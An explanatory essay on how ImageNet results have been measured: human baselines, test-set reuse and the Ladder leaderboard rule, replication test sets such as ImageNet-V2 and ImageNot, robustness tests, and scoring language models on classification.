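Karpathy (2014) explains in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* that it was difficult to find someone who could do the task at all. The annotator saw a photograph next to the list of 1,000 classes, each with 13 example images, and picked five classes. The lab considered hiring Mechanical Turk workers or undergraduates, but even lab members who knew the challenge well kept overlooking classes. Karpathy then used GoogLeNet's predictions to shorten the list to about 100 classes per photograph, but people still had error rates as high as 13% to 15%.

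In the end Karpathy practised on 500 validation images and then labelled 1,500 randomly chosen test images, at about one a minute. Another annotator practised less and labelled fewer:

| | Karpathy | The other annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Practice images | 500 | 100 |
| Test images labelled | 1,500 | 258 |
| Annotator's top-5 error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet's top-5 error on the same images | 6.8% | 5.8% |

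Karpathy got 76 photographs wrong and GoogLeNet 102. The organisers reported a one-sided p-value of 0.022, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a lead this large about 2% of the time. Karpathy and GoogLeNet labelled the same photographs, but the organisers' test treats their scores as if they came from separate sets. Exactly one of them was right on 118 photographs (Karpathy on 72, GoogLeNet on 46). A rough test on those 118 gives a p-value of about 0.01, so the evidence that Karpathy beat GoogLeNet is a little stronger than the organisers reported. The result is very weak evidence about people in general, since the other annotator made twice as many errors as GoogLeNet.

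The organisers also estimated the two annotators' combined accuracy. On the 204 images both had labelled, at least one was right on all but five, an error rate of 2.4% compared with GoogLeNet's 4.9%. But the pair had up to ten guesses per image, while GoogLeNet had only five.

### Different kinds of mistakes

The organisers went through Karpathy's and GoogLeNet's mistakes by hand and sorted them by cause. These are the main groups:

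| Cause of the mistake | Karpathy (76 mistakes) | GoogLeNet (102 mistakes) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine distinctions, such as breeds of dog | 28 | 7 |
| Not knowing that the class was on the list | 18 | none |
| Several listed objects in one photograph | 12 | 24 |
| Too few example images of the class | 4 | none |
| Small or thin object | none | 22 |
| Photo filter that changed the colours or contrast | none | 13 |
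| Drawing, toy, statue or other abstract form | none | 6 |

Fine distinctions account for 37% of Karpathy's mistakes and unfamiliar classes for 24%. These and four cases with too few examples make up about two-thirds of his mistakes. They came from not knowing the list or the species well enough, and more practice would have prevented many of them. GoogLeNet typically made mistakes on photographs that people find easy, such as an ant on a stem or someone holding a quill. A person can recognize the quill from a few feathers near a hand.

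### How 5.1% became "human level"

In February 2015, Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun at Microsoft reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on the full test set by combining six networks. Their paper, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), was subtitled "Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification". The same month, Ioffe and Szegedy at Google reported 4.82% in *Batch Normalization* (2015) and wrote that this exceeded the estimated accuracy of "human raters".

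Later accounts soon omitted that the human result came from a single annotator. In Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Researchers' Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone*, Eckel wrote that the system had "eclipsed the abilities of people" on the challenge's classes. VentureBeat's *Microsoft researchers say their newest deep learning system beats humans and Google* gave 5.1% as the error rate "among humans". Even the lab's public version of the labelling page credits the figure to "our best annotators", although only one person achieved it.

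The margin was also small. An error rate of 4.94% on Karpathy's 1,500 photographs would mean 74 mistakes, two fewer than Karpathy made. The 95% range around Karpathy's score, calculated the same way as GoogLeNet's, runs from about 4.0% to 6.2% and includes both the Microsoft and the Google results. ResNet's 3.57% at the end of 2015 was the first winning score clearly below that range.

The Microsoft researchers were more careful in the text than in their subtitle. They wrote that machines still made obvious errors on everyday things, and that their result did not mean machine vision was better than human vision at recognising objects in general. Their system made no top-5 errors in 113 classes, but its top-5 error rate was 49% for "letter opener" and 38% for "spotlight". Sun told Eckel that computers still make mistakes telling a sheep from a cow, which people do easily. He said computers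 are better than people at telling breeds of sheep apart.

Karpathy responded to the announcements in an update to the original post: "Human accuracy is not a point. It lives on a tradeoff curve." Error falls with more effort and expertise. Karpathy put the error of lab members with little training at up to 15%, and guessed that a group of very dedicated experts might reach 3%, with 2% as an optimistic limit. Nobody has tested this guess. The year in which programs overtook people therefore depends on which people are compared. The winning program passed the lab members in 2013, Karpathy in 2015 and the imagined experts, barely, in 2016.

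### Five trained people and a different scoring rule

Shankar and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, in which five of the researchers themselves took the test. They trained specifically to avoid the mistakes that Karpathy had made:

- **Fine distinctions.** They drilled on groups such as terriers, monkeys and rays, with immediate feedback. They also wrote a labelling guide with entries for 431 classes, and asked a dog show judge with 20 years' experience about difficult breeds.
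- **Unfamiliar classes.** Their interface let them search for a class or browse the WordNet hierarchy.
- **Too few examples.** They could look at 100 training images of each class while labelling, where Karpathy had 13.

Each of them then labelled 2,000 images over four weeks, half from the validation set and half from a newer collection of photographs. The median time was 26 seconds per image, though one image took 40 minutes. Their score was multi-label accuracy, which counts any valid label as correct.

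Here are the results on the 1,000 validation images, in per cent. FixRes, the best model in the comparison, was trained on a billion Instagram pictures before ImageNet.

| | All classes | Without dogs | Objects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 91.9 | 94.2 | 97.0 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 96.9 | 98.3 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 98.4 | 99.1 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 97.3 | 98.8 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 98.7 | 98.8 |
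| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 84.9 | 82.5 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 96.0 | 95.0 |

On all classes, three of the five people did better than FixRes, and E's lead was statistically significant (p = 0.037). Shankar and colleagues report that all five were between 3 and 9 points more accurate than the models of early 2015, when the first claims of superhuman accuracy appeared. Those models may still have beaten Karpathy under the challenge's own rule. The new experiment changed both the training and the scoring, so it can't show how much of the difference came from each.

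The mix of classes matters as much. B was less accurate than FixRes on all classes but more accurate once the dogs were removed, and on the 590 object classes even A was more accurate than FixRes. Of the 2,000 images, ten were missed by all five people, and nine of those showed dogs and the other a monkey. Twenty-seven were missed by all 72 of the older models, and 19 of those showed objects. If the organisers had not added 90 dog breeds in 2012, people would have kept their lead for longer.

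The people who took the test also decided which answers were correct, which is a weakness of the experiment. A, B and C had reviewed the labels for these images a year earlier. They did not look at the data for six months before training, and D and E had never seen the images. Memory doesn't seem to have helped much, since A and B had the two lowest scores. When the five reviewed the answers afterwards, they mixed in predictions from models so that nobody could tell which answers came from people.

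### Going through every remaining mistake

By 2022 the best models were making so few mistakes that people could check all of them. Vijay Vasudevan and colleagues at Google did this in *When does dough become a bagel?*, using the 20,000 validation images that Shankar and colleagues had relabelled. They started with ViT-3B, a network with three billion weights, which made 676 apparent mistakes.

A panel of five researchers checked them. In 221 cases the model had given an answer that no earlier model had given, so nobody had judged it before. Each panel member judged these alone, and then the panel discussed every case they disagreed on. Some cases needed outside research. For one picture of a yellow car, the panel recognised a bridge in the background and worked out which city it was in. They then found photographs of the same kind of car in use there as a taxi, which showed that the model's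 answer, a taxi, was right.

The panel accepted the model's answer, or threw out the image or its label, in 298 of the 676 cases. This left 378 mistakes and raised the model's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. The panel called 155 of the remaining mistakes "major", meaning that someone who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong. In one, the model labelled pieces of dough as a jigsaw puzzle. In most of the others, the model confused similar things, such as two breeds of large white dog.

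The panel then repeated the review for Greedy Soups, a more accurate model. About half of its new answers also turned out to be correct or impossible to judge, and it ended up with 249 mistakes. Vasudevan and colleagues compared both models with E, the most accurate person in the earlier experiment, on the same 1,000 validation images:

| | All classes | Living things | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
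| E | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |

Greedy Soups beat E by 12 photographs, a difference of borderline statistical significance. E still did better on objects, but only by about one photograph. The comparison also slightly favours the models. The panel re-examined only photographs that one of the models had got wrong, so a wrong or missing label that hurt only E would have gone uncorrected. It also decided what belonged in a class mostly from the validation images, even when these did not match the ordinary meaning of the word. That rule gives an advantage to models trained on photographs from the same source.

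Vasudevan and colleagues also collected 68 photographs on which at least three of four strong models had made major mistakes, and suggested that researchers report scores on them separately. CoCa, the most accurate of the newer models they tried, got 42 right. Because they chose photographs that strong models had got wrong, the set is a poor guide to how often such models make obvious errors. But the results show that a model with 91% top-1 accuracy could still fail on images that people find easy.

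Reviewing mistakes this way takes experts a lot of time and has to be repeated for each new model. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) uses the labels from both studies to sort a model's errors automatically.

### Choosing a human baseline

Human accuracy on current benchmarks also depends on how people are tested. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 153 people on 960 questions about images, taken from ten benchmarks for models that handle both images and text. People who saw the image for 80 milliseconds, and the question only afterwards, got 66.9% right. People who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81.0%. Of the 20 models in the study, 13 beat the first group and 6 beat the second. People scored 16 to 21 points lower when they were offered all the original answers instead of two.

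Designers also disagree about whom to test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems plan research, recruited experts, paid them to read up on their topic for 4 to 16 hours, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. Either choice can be sensible, since a representative sample shows how a model compares with most people, while the best expert attempt is closer to what a company would want to know before replacing a specialist. Karpathy's 5.1% error rate is neither kind of baseline, because it is the average result of one unusually patient person who had learned the list of categories.

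*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that a human baseline will be too low if the participants are poorly prepared or motivated, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. It asks developers to report at least how much time participants had and what resources they could use.

The organisers of the ImageNet challenge met that standard in 2014. They published the number of annotators, how much each had practised, the time per image and the examples shown on the screen, and they counted mistakes by cause. Few benchmark designers have done as much since. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports on benchmarks of questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human score, 28 had one but omitted the number of participants, and only one mentioned a time limit.

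## Whether the scores and rankings hold up on new images

Tuning models on the validation images and then reporting results on the same images is called test-set reuse. It can make the measured accuracy higher than the true accuracy, which is what the model would achieve on an unlimited supply of photographs of the same kind. The size of the gap depends on how the researcher arrived at the models.

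### How much reuse could inflate a score

Suppose a researcher fixes k models before seeing any scores and then measures all of them on n images. Each measured error rate will differ a little from the true one because of which images happen to be in the test set. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one measurement is off by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). For k models, the chance that at least one is off by that much is at most k times as large. This is the starting point for Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*. Setting the bound equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives the largest gap to expect:

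ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / 2n)

With 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, the gap is 0.6 percentage points for one model, 1.0 for a thousand and 1.3 for a million. Testing a million models instead of one only about doubles the gap because k, the number of models, is inside a logarithm.

Researchers do not work this way, however. They look at the scores, keep what worked and try again, so each new model depends on the test images through the earlier scores, and the formula no longer applies. Blum and Hardt show how bad this can get with an attack that ignores the photographs altogether. For a test with two classes, it goes as follows:

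1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%.
3. For each image, give the answer that most of the kept lists give.

Each kept list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these slight advantages. The combined list therefore beats 50%, although its author has learned nothing that would help on a new image. By a rough calculation, the gain from this attack is a little over a fifth of √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of images. With 50,000 images, that is about 2 points for 500 submissions and 10 points for 10,000.

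The attack is much weaker on a test with 1,000 classes, because a random answer is right only 0.1% of the time. Vitaly Feldman, Roy Frostig and Moritz Hardt argued in 2019 that, more generally, having many classes reduces overfitting from reusing a test. This gives some support to Hendrycks and Woodside's remark that ImageNet's many categories made its scores harder to game.

### The Ladder

The attack works because the leaderboard returns an exact score for every submission. Blum and Hardt propose a rule, the Ladder, that gives out less information:

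- The organiser chooses a step size, for example half a percentage point.
- If a submission beats the team's best score so far by more than the step, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
- Otherwise the organiser repeats the old best score.

A team that submits a slight variation of its program therefore does not find out whether the variation was slightly better or worse. A score can improve by a full step only a limited number of times, so there are relatively few possible sequences of feedback. Blum and Hardt apply the bound for fixed models to all of these sequences at once and show that, whatever the team does, the published best score stays within about (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true one, again leaving out a constant.

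For a test set of 50,000 images, this guarantee is fairly loose. It is about 7 points for 500 submissions, not much better than the 10 points above. But it is still only about 8 points for a million submissions, where the ordinary leaderboard has no useful guarantee.

The Ladder did much better than its guarantee in experiments. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 labels. The ordinary leaderboard gave the combined list a score well above 50%, while the Ladder's score stayed within the range that luck alone would produce. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from 200 teams to a Kaggle contest on photo quality. Both rules produced nearly the same rankings, with a few changes in the top ten. These changes mean little, because only two of the other nine submissions differed significantly from the leader.

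The Ladder rule is weaker when one team holds many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so a separate Ladder for each team would have given limited protection against a team like Baidu's, which used at least 30 accounts. Blum and Hardt also describe a stricter version that has one Ladder for each place in the ranking and does not depend on knowing who is submitting.

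### A second test set made by the same recipe

These bounds describe the worst case. To find out what had actually happened, Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar built a new test set for ImageNet, described in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. No model could have adapted to these images, because nobody had seen them.

The researchers who built ImageNet-V2 followed the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. They searched Flickr, a photo website, for pictures uploaded in about the same period as the originals, and showed them to Mechanical Turk workers in grids of 48, with the same instructions. At least ten workers judged each picture. A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who say that it shows its class. For each class, the researchers also measured the selection frequencies of some original validation images,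 then picked ten new pictures whose frequencies had a similar spread. The new set has 10,000 images.

Here are some of the results, in per cent top-1 accuracy:

| Model | Original images | New images | Drop | Rank on original images | Rank on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
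| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 65 | 65 |

On new images, the models' scores fell sharply, but their ranking hardly changed. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop that Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress. Chance cannot explain the drop, because scores on 10,000 images are uncertain by only about one percentage point either way.

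Scores fell on the new images either because reuse of the validation images had inflated the old scores or because the new photographs were harder. Recht and colleagues argue that the new photographs were harder. If reuse were the cause, later models should have lost the most accuracy, because they had more opportunity to adapt to the validation images. Instead, each additional point of accuracy on the original images went with an additional 1.11 points on the new ones, so the more accurate models tended to lose less.

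They also offer a simple model of why the order survived. Each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the two. If difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², a classifier with skill s has accuracy

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Harder photographs raise μ and lower everyone's accuracy, but a classifier with more skill still scores higher.

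The model fits the table well. Converting each accuracy into a position on the normal curve shows that all six classifiers moved down by 0.32 to 0.36 standard deviations, so a single increase in difficulty explains nearly all of the drops in the table. The same calculation weakens the argument from the slope of 1.11. The normal curve flattens towards 100%, so the best classifiers lose fewer percentage points even when all classifiers move down by the same amount. In standard deviations, PNASNet lost slightly more than AlexNet (0.36 against 0.32). The slope therefore rules out a large effect of reuse but not a small one.

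Recht and colleagues then showed how much the choice of photographs matters by drawing two more test sets from the same candidates:

| How they chose the ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Change in top-1 accuracy | Change in top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| To match the original images | 73% | −11.8 | −8.2 |
| At random from those that at least 70% of workers selected | 85% | −3.2 | −1.2 |
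| The ten that workers selected most often | 93% | +2.1 | +1.8 |

All three sets come from Flickr, and the team removed wrongly labelled pictures from each by hand. Yet accuracy is 14 points higher on the easiest set than on the hardest, a gap about as large as the range among all the post-AlexNet convolutional networks they tested. An accuracy of 76% on ImageNet therefore depends partly on how strictly the organisers selected their pictures in 2012.

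### Why the matched photographs were harder

The images in the matched set had about the same selection frequency as the originals, so it was odd that models scored so much lower on them. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop in accuracy to the matching process.

Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how many people would select a picture. Engstrom and colleagues explain the consequence with two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If someone flips every coin ten times, a few of the fair coins will land heads every time. Those coins then have the same record as the coins that always land heads, but they would still land heads only about half the time in later flips.

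Most of the Flickr candidates were poor pictures of their class, whereas the validation images had already passed one round of selection. A Flickr picture that seven out of ten workers selected is therefore more likely than a validation image with the same result to be a mediocre picture that scored well by chance. In a simplified model with illustrative numbers, matching with ten workers produces a set that is 71% like the original images and 29% like the unfiltered candidates. By the same formula, reaching 95% would take 76 workers per picture.

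Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image again. Workers selected the original images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. In the earlier measurement, workers had selected the new images slightly more often, at 73% against 71%. Both rates rose partly because the team screened its workers more strictly, but this should not affect the comparison much because the workers did not know which images were new.

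They then estimated how accurate the models would have been if the new images had matched the old ones. Reweighting the images by the new measurements reduced the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Measurements from 40 workers still contain some noise, and a statistical correction for it reduced the gap to 4.6. A fuller model of the noise put the gap at 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. About 8 of the original 11.7 points thus came from how Recht and colleagues had selected the images.

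The remaining 3.6 points are probably an upper limit on the effect of reuse, since other factors also contribute to them. The correction doesn't account for some workers accepting more images than others regardless of content. The original images had also passed workers' checks twice, years apart, while the new ones had passed only once. For this group of models, the correction lowered the slope from 1.13 to 1.01, with an uncertainty of 0.09, so a one-point gain on the old images still came with a gain of about one point on the new ones.

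### What happens when only the reuse differs

Anyone who builds a new test set risks collecting a different kind of photograph. A cleaner method is to split one dataset at random, let people tune their programs on one part, and hold back the other. Kaggle does this in its contests, where competitors see their scores on a public part of the test data while the contest runs, and their scores on a private part decide the final ranking.

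Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests. In most of the 34 contests that used plain accuracy, the average difference between public and private accuracy was within 2 points and was negative about as often as positive. Five contests had larger differences, but one had not split its data randomly and the other four had very little test data, including one whose 4,000 test examples came from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting, and the ImageNet validation set has 50,000.

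There were signs of mild overfitting. Among the top tenth of submissions, the gap between public and private scores was larger than chance would usually produce, though typically less than one point. Four of the contests had about 6,000 to 35,000 submissions each, so the worst case from the theory clearly did not occur.

Roelofs and colleagues conclude that limits on test-set reuse may not make results more reliable. But Kaggle itself limits how often competitors may submit, as Blum and Hardt point out, so the contests show only that reuse does little harm under a limit. Kaggle contests also usually last a few months, while researchers have used the ImageNet validation images for more than a decade.

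The challenge's organisers divided the validation and test images at random and kept the test set hidden. It therefore seems to be the kind of second test set, split off at random and hidden for years, that Recht and colleagues wrote they did not know of for ImageNet. Teams that reported both validation and test scores found almost no difference. In 2015, for example, after researchers had been tuning on the validation images for three years, Ioffe and Szegedy reported a top-5 error of 4.9% on those images and 4.8% on the hidden ones. Few have made the comparison since the competition ended, so there is little evidence about the years when most of the reuse of the validation images took place.

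### Why reuse did so little damage

One explanation is that the models are very similar. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If models with the same accuracies had made their mistakes independently, the figure would have been 62%.

Similarity between models matters because a test set that happens to contain slightly too many easy pictures for one network will probably contain too many for a similar network as well. Testing the second network therefore adds little risk of a misleading score. With the ordinary bound, researchers could test about 257,000 models fixed in advance on 50,000 images and have a 95% chance that every score was within one point of the true value. Allowing for the similarity raises that number of models about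 fourfold. Mania and colleagues also extend the theory to models that researchers choose after seeing scores, but the fourfold increase applies only to models fixed in advance.

Similarity between models also makes comparisons more precise. If two models are equally accurate and exactly one of them is right on 15% of the images, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 0.17 points on 50,000 images, by a hand calculation. It would be about 0.28 points if their mistakes were independent. Subtracting one score from the other cancels part of their uncertainty, which is one reason a ranking can be more reliable than the scores in it.

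Nearly all of the 66 models were convolutional networks trained on the same images. Newer models have different designs and training data, so their predictions may agree less, which would weaken this protection.

Blum and Hardt suggest another reason. If researchers pay attention to a new model only when it clearly beats the previous best, they are following something close to the Ladder rule without intending to. This seems plausible for published work, where a new method usually has to improve on earlier results to attract notice. It is less plausible for private tuning, where researchers can see every small change in the score. Both explanations could be true, and the available evidence does not show how much each contributes.

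### Other datasets

ImageNet-V2 has the same classes, the same source and nearly the same selection process as the original. Simon Kornblith, Jonathon Shlens and Quoc Le went further in 2019 by testing 16 networks on 12 other image datasets, including CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ImageNet correlated strongly with accuracy on the other datasets, at 0.99 when they reused the networks' ImageNet features and 0.96 when they continued training on the new data. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) point out in *ImageNot* that when the networks were trained from scratch, their ranking did not carry over cleanly to some of the smaller and older datasets.

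Salaudeen and Hardt wanted to know whether the ranking depended on ImageNet. They built ImageNot, a dataset similar in size to ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible. It has 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each. They took the classes from WordNet, as the ImageNet team did, but excluded everything in ImageNet. They took the images from LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned pictures from the web. They used a language model to pick the pictures whose captions came closest to the definition of each class. Nobody checked the result, so the labels are much less reliable than ImageNet's. The two datasets look so different that a network trained to tell which one a picture came from was right 97% of the time.

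They then trained nine well-known designs on ImageNot from scratch, from AlexNet to the more recent EfficientNet V2 and ConvNeXt. They gave every design the same limited amount of tuning and changed the settings only if a network failed to train, to avoid adjusting the training until the designs ranked in the order they expected.

All nine designs ranked in the same order on the new dataset as on ImageNet. Accuracy was much lower on the new dataset, at about 40% for AlexNet and 60% for EfficientNet V2, compared with 57% and 85% on ImageNet. But improvements relative to AlexNet were almost the same on the two datasets. EfficientNet V2, for example, was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both.

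This is good evidence that the main advances of the 2010s did not depend on ImageNet's particular classes, photographs or clean labels. It is weaker evidence about how designs with similar scores rank, because Salaudeen and Hardt chose designs that had each been a milestone, and several have scores that are far apart. When they trained the same designs on CIFAR-10, most of the best ones had overlapping results across training runs. Labels mattered more when networks were reused for another task, since networks trained on ImageNet were a better starting point for CIFAR-10 than networks trained on ImageNot.

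Like ImageNet, ImageNot consists of pictures from the web, each labeled with the name of a thing. In 2023, Alex Fang, Simon Kornblith and Ludwig Schmidt tested models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six datasets collected for practical purposes, such as identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras or classifying land in satellite images. On several, the models with higher ImageNet accuracy were not consistently better. For some tasks, changes to the training, such as altering the images in more ways, helped when a better network did not.

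Kornblith worked on both studies, and their results contradict each other less than they seem to. Most of the datasets in the 2019 study were benchmarks made from web photographs, like ImageNet. A better ImageNet model is therefore likely to do better on tasks that resemble ImageNet, but a hospital or a wildlife survey should test candidate models on its own images.

### Unusual photographs, drawings and textures

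Other researchers have kept the ImageNet classes and changed the way the objects appear. The drops in accuracy can be far larger than on ImageNet-V2:

- **Unusual views.** ObjectNet, a test set from 2019, shows objects from odd angles, rotated and against unexpected backgrounds. According to Salaudeen and Hardt, its makers found a drop of 40–45% in top-1 accuracy for standard ImageNet models.
- **Damaged images.** Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich added noise, blur and artificial snow, among other things, to the validation images. Accuracy fell considerably. They also found that ResNets were more accurate than AlexNet overall but hardly more robust, once they allowed for the difference in accuracy on clean images.
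- **Conflicting shape and texture.** In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the outline of one object and the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people named one of the two, they chose the shape about 96% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet chose it about 22% of the time.

The experiment with shape and texture helps explain the other results. In ordinary photographs, elephant skin nearly always comes with an elephant, so a network can score well by recognising the skin alone. Researchers call this a shortcut. It raises the score on any test set where textures and objects appear together in the usual way, including ImageNet-V2, and fails when they don't. Shortcuts don't come from reusing the test set, and hiding the labels would not prevent them.

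Shortcuts can also change the ranking. Ozbulak and colleagues compared twelve self-supervised models, which learn from photographs without labels and need labels only to train a final layer. All twelve used the same network, a ResNet-50. The team tested them on the validation images, on ImageNet-V2, on ImageNet-Rendition (paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of 200 of the classes) and on ImageNet-Sketch (drawings without colour or texture). Here are six of the models, in per cent top-1 accuracy:

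| Model | Validation | ImageNet-V2 | Rendition | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 75.1 | 61.4 | 18.9 | 19.2 |
| SwAV | 75.0 | 61.3 | 18.7 | 19.3 |
| MoCo | 74.4 | 61.1 | 24.4 | 26.1 |
| BYOL | 73.1 | 59.7 | 20.6 | 21.4 |
| DeepC | 70.0 | 56.7 | 19.0 | 19.6 |
| SimCLR | 67.5 | 52.8 | 15.1 | 15.2 |

DINO ranked first of the twelve models on the validation images and on ImageNet-V2, but seventh on Rendition and eighth on Sketch. MoCo rose from third to first on both, and DINO's five-point lead over DeepC disappeared. A rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Calculated from the published ranks of all twelve models, it is 0.92 between the validation images and ImageNet-V2, and about 0.6 between the validation images and either Rendition or Sketch.

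A model that gives each classifier a single skill level cannot explain this result, because a more skilled classifier would do better on every set of images. Recognising a drawing evidently takes abilities that the validation images hardly test. The single-skill model works for ImageNet-V2 because its photographs require the same abilities as the validation images.

### Three inferences from a score

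Freiesleben and Zezulka offer a way to sort this evidence. They compare a benchmark to a psychological test, whose score supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions. They divide the conclusion that a good ImageNet model is good at image classification into three inferences, each with its own conditions:

- **Generalization** goes from the error on the test images to the error on unseen images of the same kind. It requires that the model does not depend on the test images, that the images are a random sample from one source, and that there are enough of them.
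- **Extrapolation** goes from ImageNet to other image datasets. It requires that results stay similar when the data and the task change, and that one scoring rule is informative about others.
- **Conceptualization** goes from datasets to image classification as such. It requires that the task captures the essentials of classification, that the pictures represent their classes, and that the scoring rule reflects success.

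They consider generalization well supported, apart from some concern about reuse. Evidence since 2019 mostly supports this view. Reusing the test images meant that models were no longer independent of them, but this probably inflated scores by no more than a few points, and in 2015 by almost nothing. It is harder to say which new images count as "of the same kind." A small change in how strictly workers selected the pictures changed accuracy by more than ten points, so the scores generalize only to images selected in nearly the same way.

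No one could have predicted a model's accuracy on ObjectNet, ImageNot or a set of sketches from its accuracy on ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka think the rankings still extrapolate, since better ImageNet models also tend to do better elsewhere. They are right about web photographs of objects, but they apply the claim to essentially all image-classification tasks, and the results on practical datasets and drawings suggest that this is too broad.

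Conceptualization depends more on argument than on experiments. Freiesleben and Zezulka find it plausible within a certain scope and object mainly to the single label and the top-5 rule, which can give full credit to a list with four absurd guesses and none to a list of five plausible ones. Better labels and a different scoring rule would fix such cases but not the problem with texture, because any rule based only on the answers gives full credit to a program that recognises elephants by their skin. Whether that counts as classifying images is partly a matter of definition, but it is not what most people mean by it.

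### Are rankings what a benchmark establishes?

In the essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt calls model rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that a good benchmark should aim above all for robust rankings, and that it may not need clean labels to achieve them.

The rankings hold up well where models are several points apart. Fisher vectors, AlexNet, ResNet and NASNet rank in the same order on ImageNet-V2 as on the original images. The nine designs also rank in the same order on ImageNot, where accuracy is lower by a quarter or more. ImageNet results in 2015 indicated that residual connections were a real advance, and other large collections of web photographs would have confirmed this.

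The ranking holds up less well when models' scores are close. Ozbulak and colleagues note that most new self-supervised methods improve on their predecessors by only about one point on ImageNet. ImageNet-V2 is too small to confirm such a difference reliably, and a model one point behind on ImageNet can be clearly ahead on drawings. Relabelling the validation images also changes the order of the best models. Since 2019, much of the competition at the top of the ranking has been over differences of this size, so first place on ImageNet is now weak evidence, even of how models rank against each other.

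The rankings may also be stable partly because of the models chosen. AlexNet is so much weaker than EfficientNet V2 that almost any reasonable test would rank them correctly. A fairer test would compare models that have similar ImageNet scores but were trained in different ways. Ozbulak and colleagues did this and found that the ranking was stable only on photographs similar to the originals.

Finally, a ranking does not help with decisions that depend on how often a model is right. A company that wants to sort photographs automatically needs to know whether the best model will mislabel 5% of its pictures or 50%. The company can use ImageNet to choose which models to try, but it has to measure the error rate on its own pictures.

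## Generative models: scoring answers when no single one is right

The organisers' software scored each ImageNet challenge entry by comparing five class names with one stored label for each photograph. *Eval Factsheets* classifies this as automatic, reference-based scoring. The method rarely suits generative models, which produce text, images or other content. A request for a poem about a strawberry, or a picture of one, has countless good answers, and almost none will match one stored in advance.

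In 2015 Russakovsky and colleagues, who organised the challenge, wrote that people might have to judge programs' predictions after they were made, because recording even one clean label in advance for each of several billion images would cost too much. They also noted that such a test would measure precision (the share of a program's answers that are right) but not recall (the share of what is in the images that the program finds). The later relabellings of the validation set partly worked this way, because people judged labels that models had proposed. If the task is to write a poem, a complete list of right answers would be impossible to make at any cost.

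### ImageNet's own task, given to language models

Scoring becomes harder even when the right answer is one of the 1,000 class names. In their study of multimodal models, Kisel and colleagues gave ImageNet photographs to GPT-4o and four open models, all of which reply in free text. They used 31,250 validation images from 625 classes, leaving out most wild animals, and scored the replies in three ways:

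- **Exact match.** The prompt lists all 1,000 names and asks for one of them. A reply that differs from every name on the list, apart from capital letters, counts as wrong.
- **Nearest name.** The prompt is the same, but software replaces a reply from outside the list with the class name closest to it in meaning. It finds that name with a text encoder, a network that turns phrases into lists of numbers so that similar phrases get similar numbers.
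- **Free description.** The model gets no list and names the object in its own words. The encoder then picks the nearest class name.

Here is the accuracy of four of the models on the original labels, in per cent:

| Model | Exact match | Nearest name | Free description | Replies outside the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4 | 76.4 | 70.9 | 5.3 |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.1 | 64.3 | 59.2 | 0.9 |
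| Qwen3-VL | 63.9 | 66.7 | 68.7 | 10.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4 | 52.7 | 62.0 | 26.8 |

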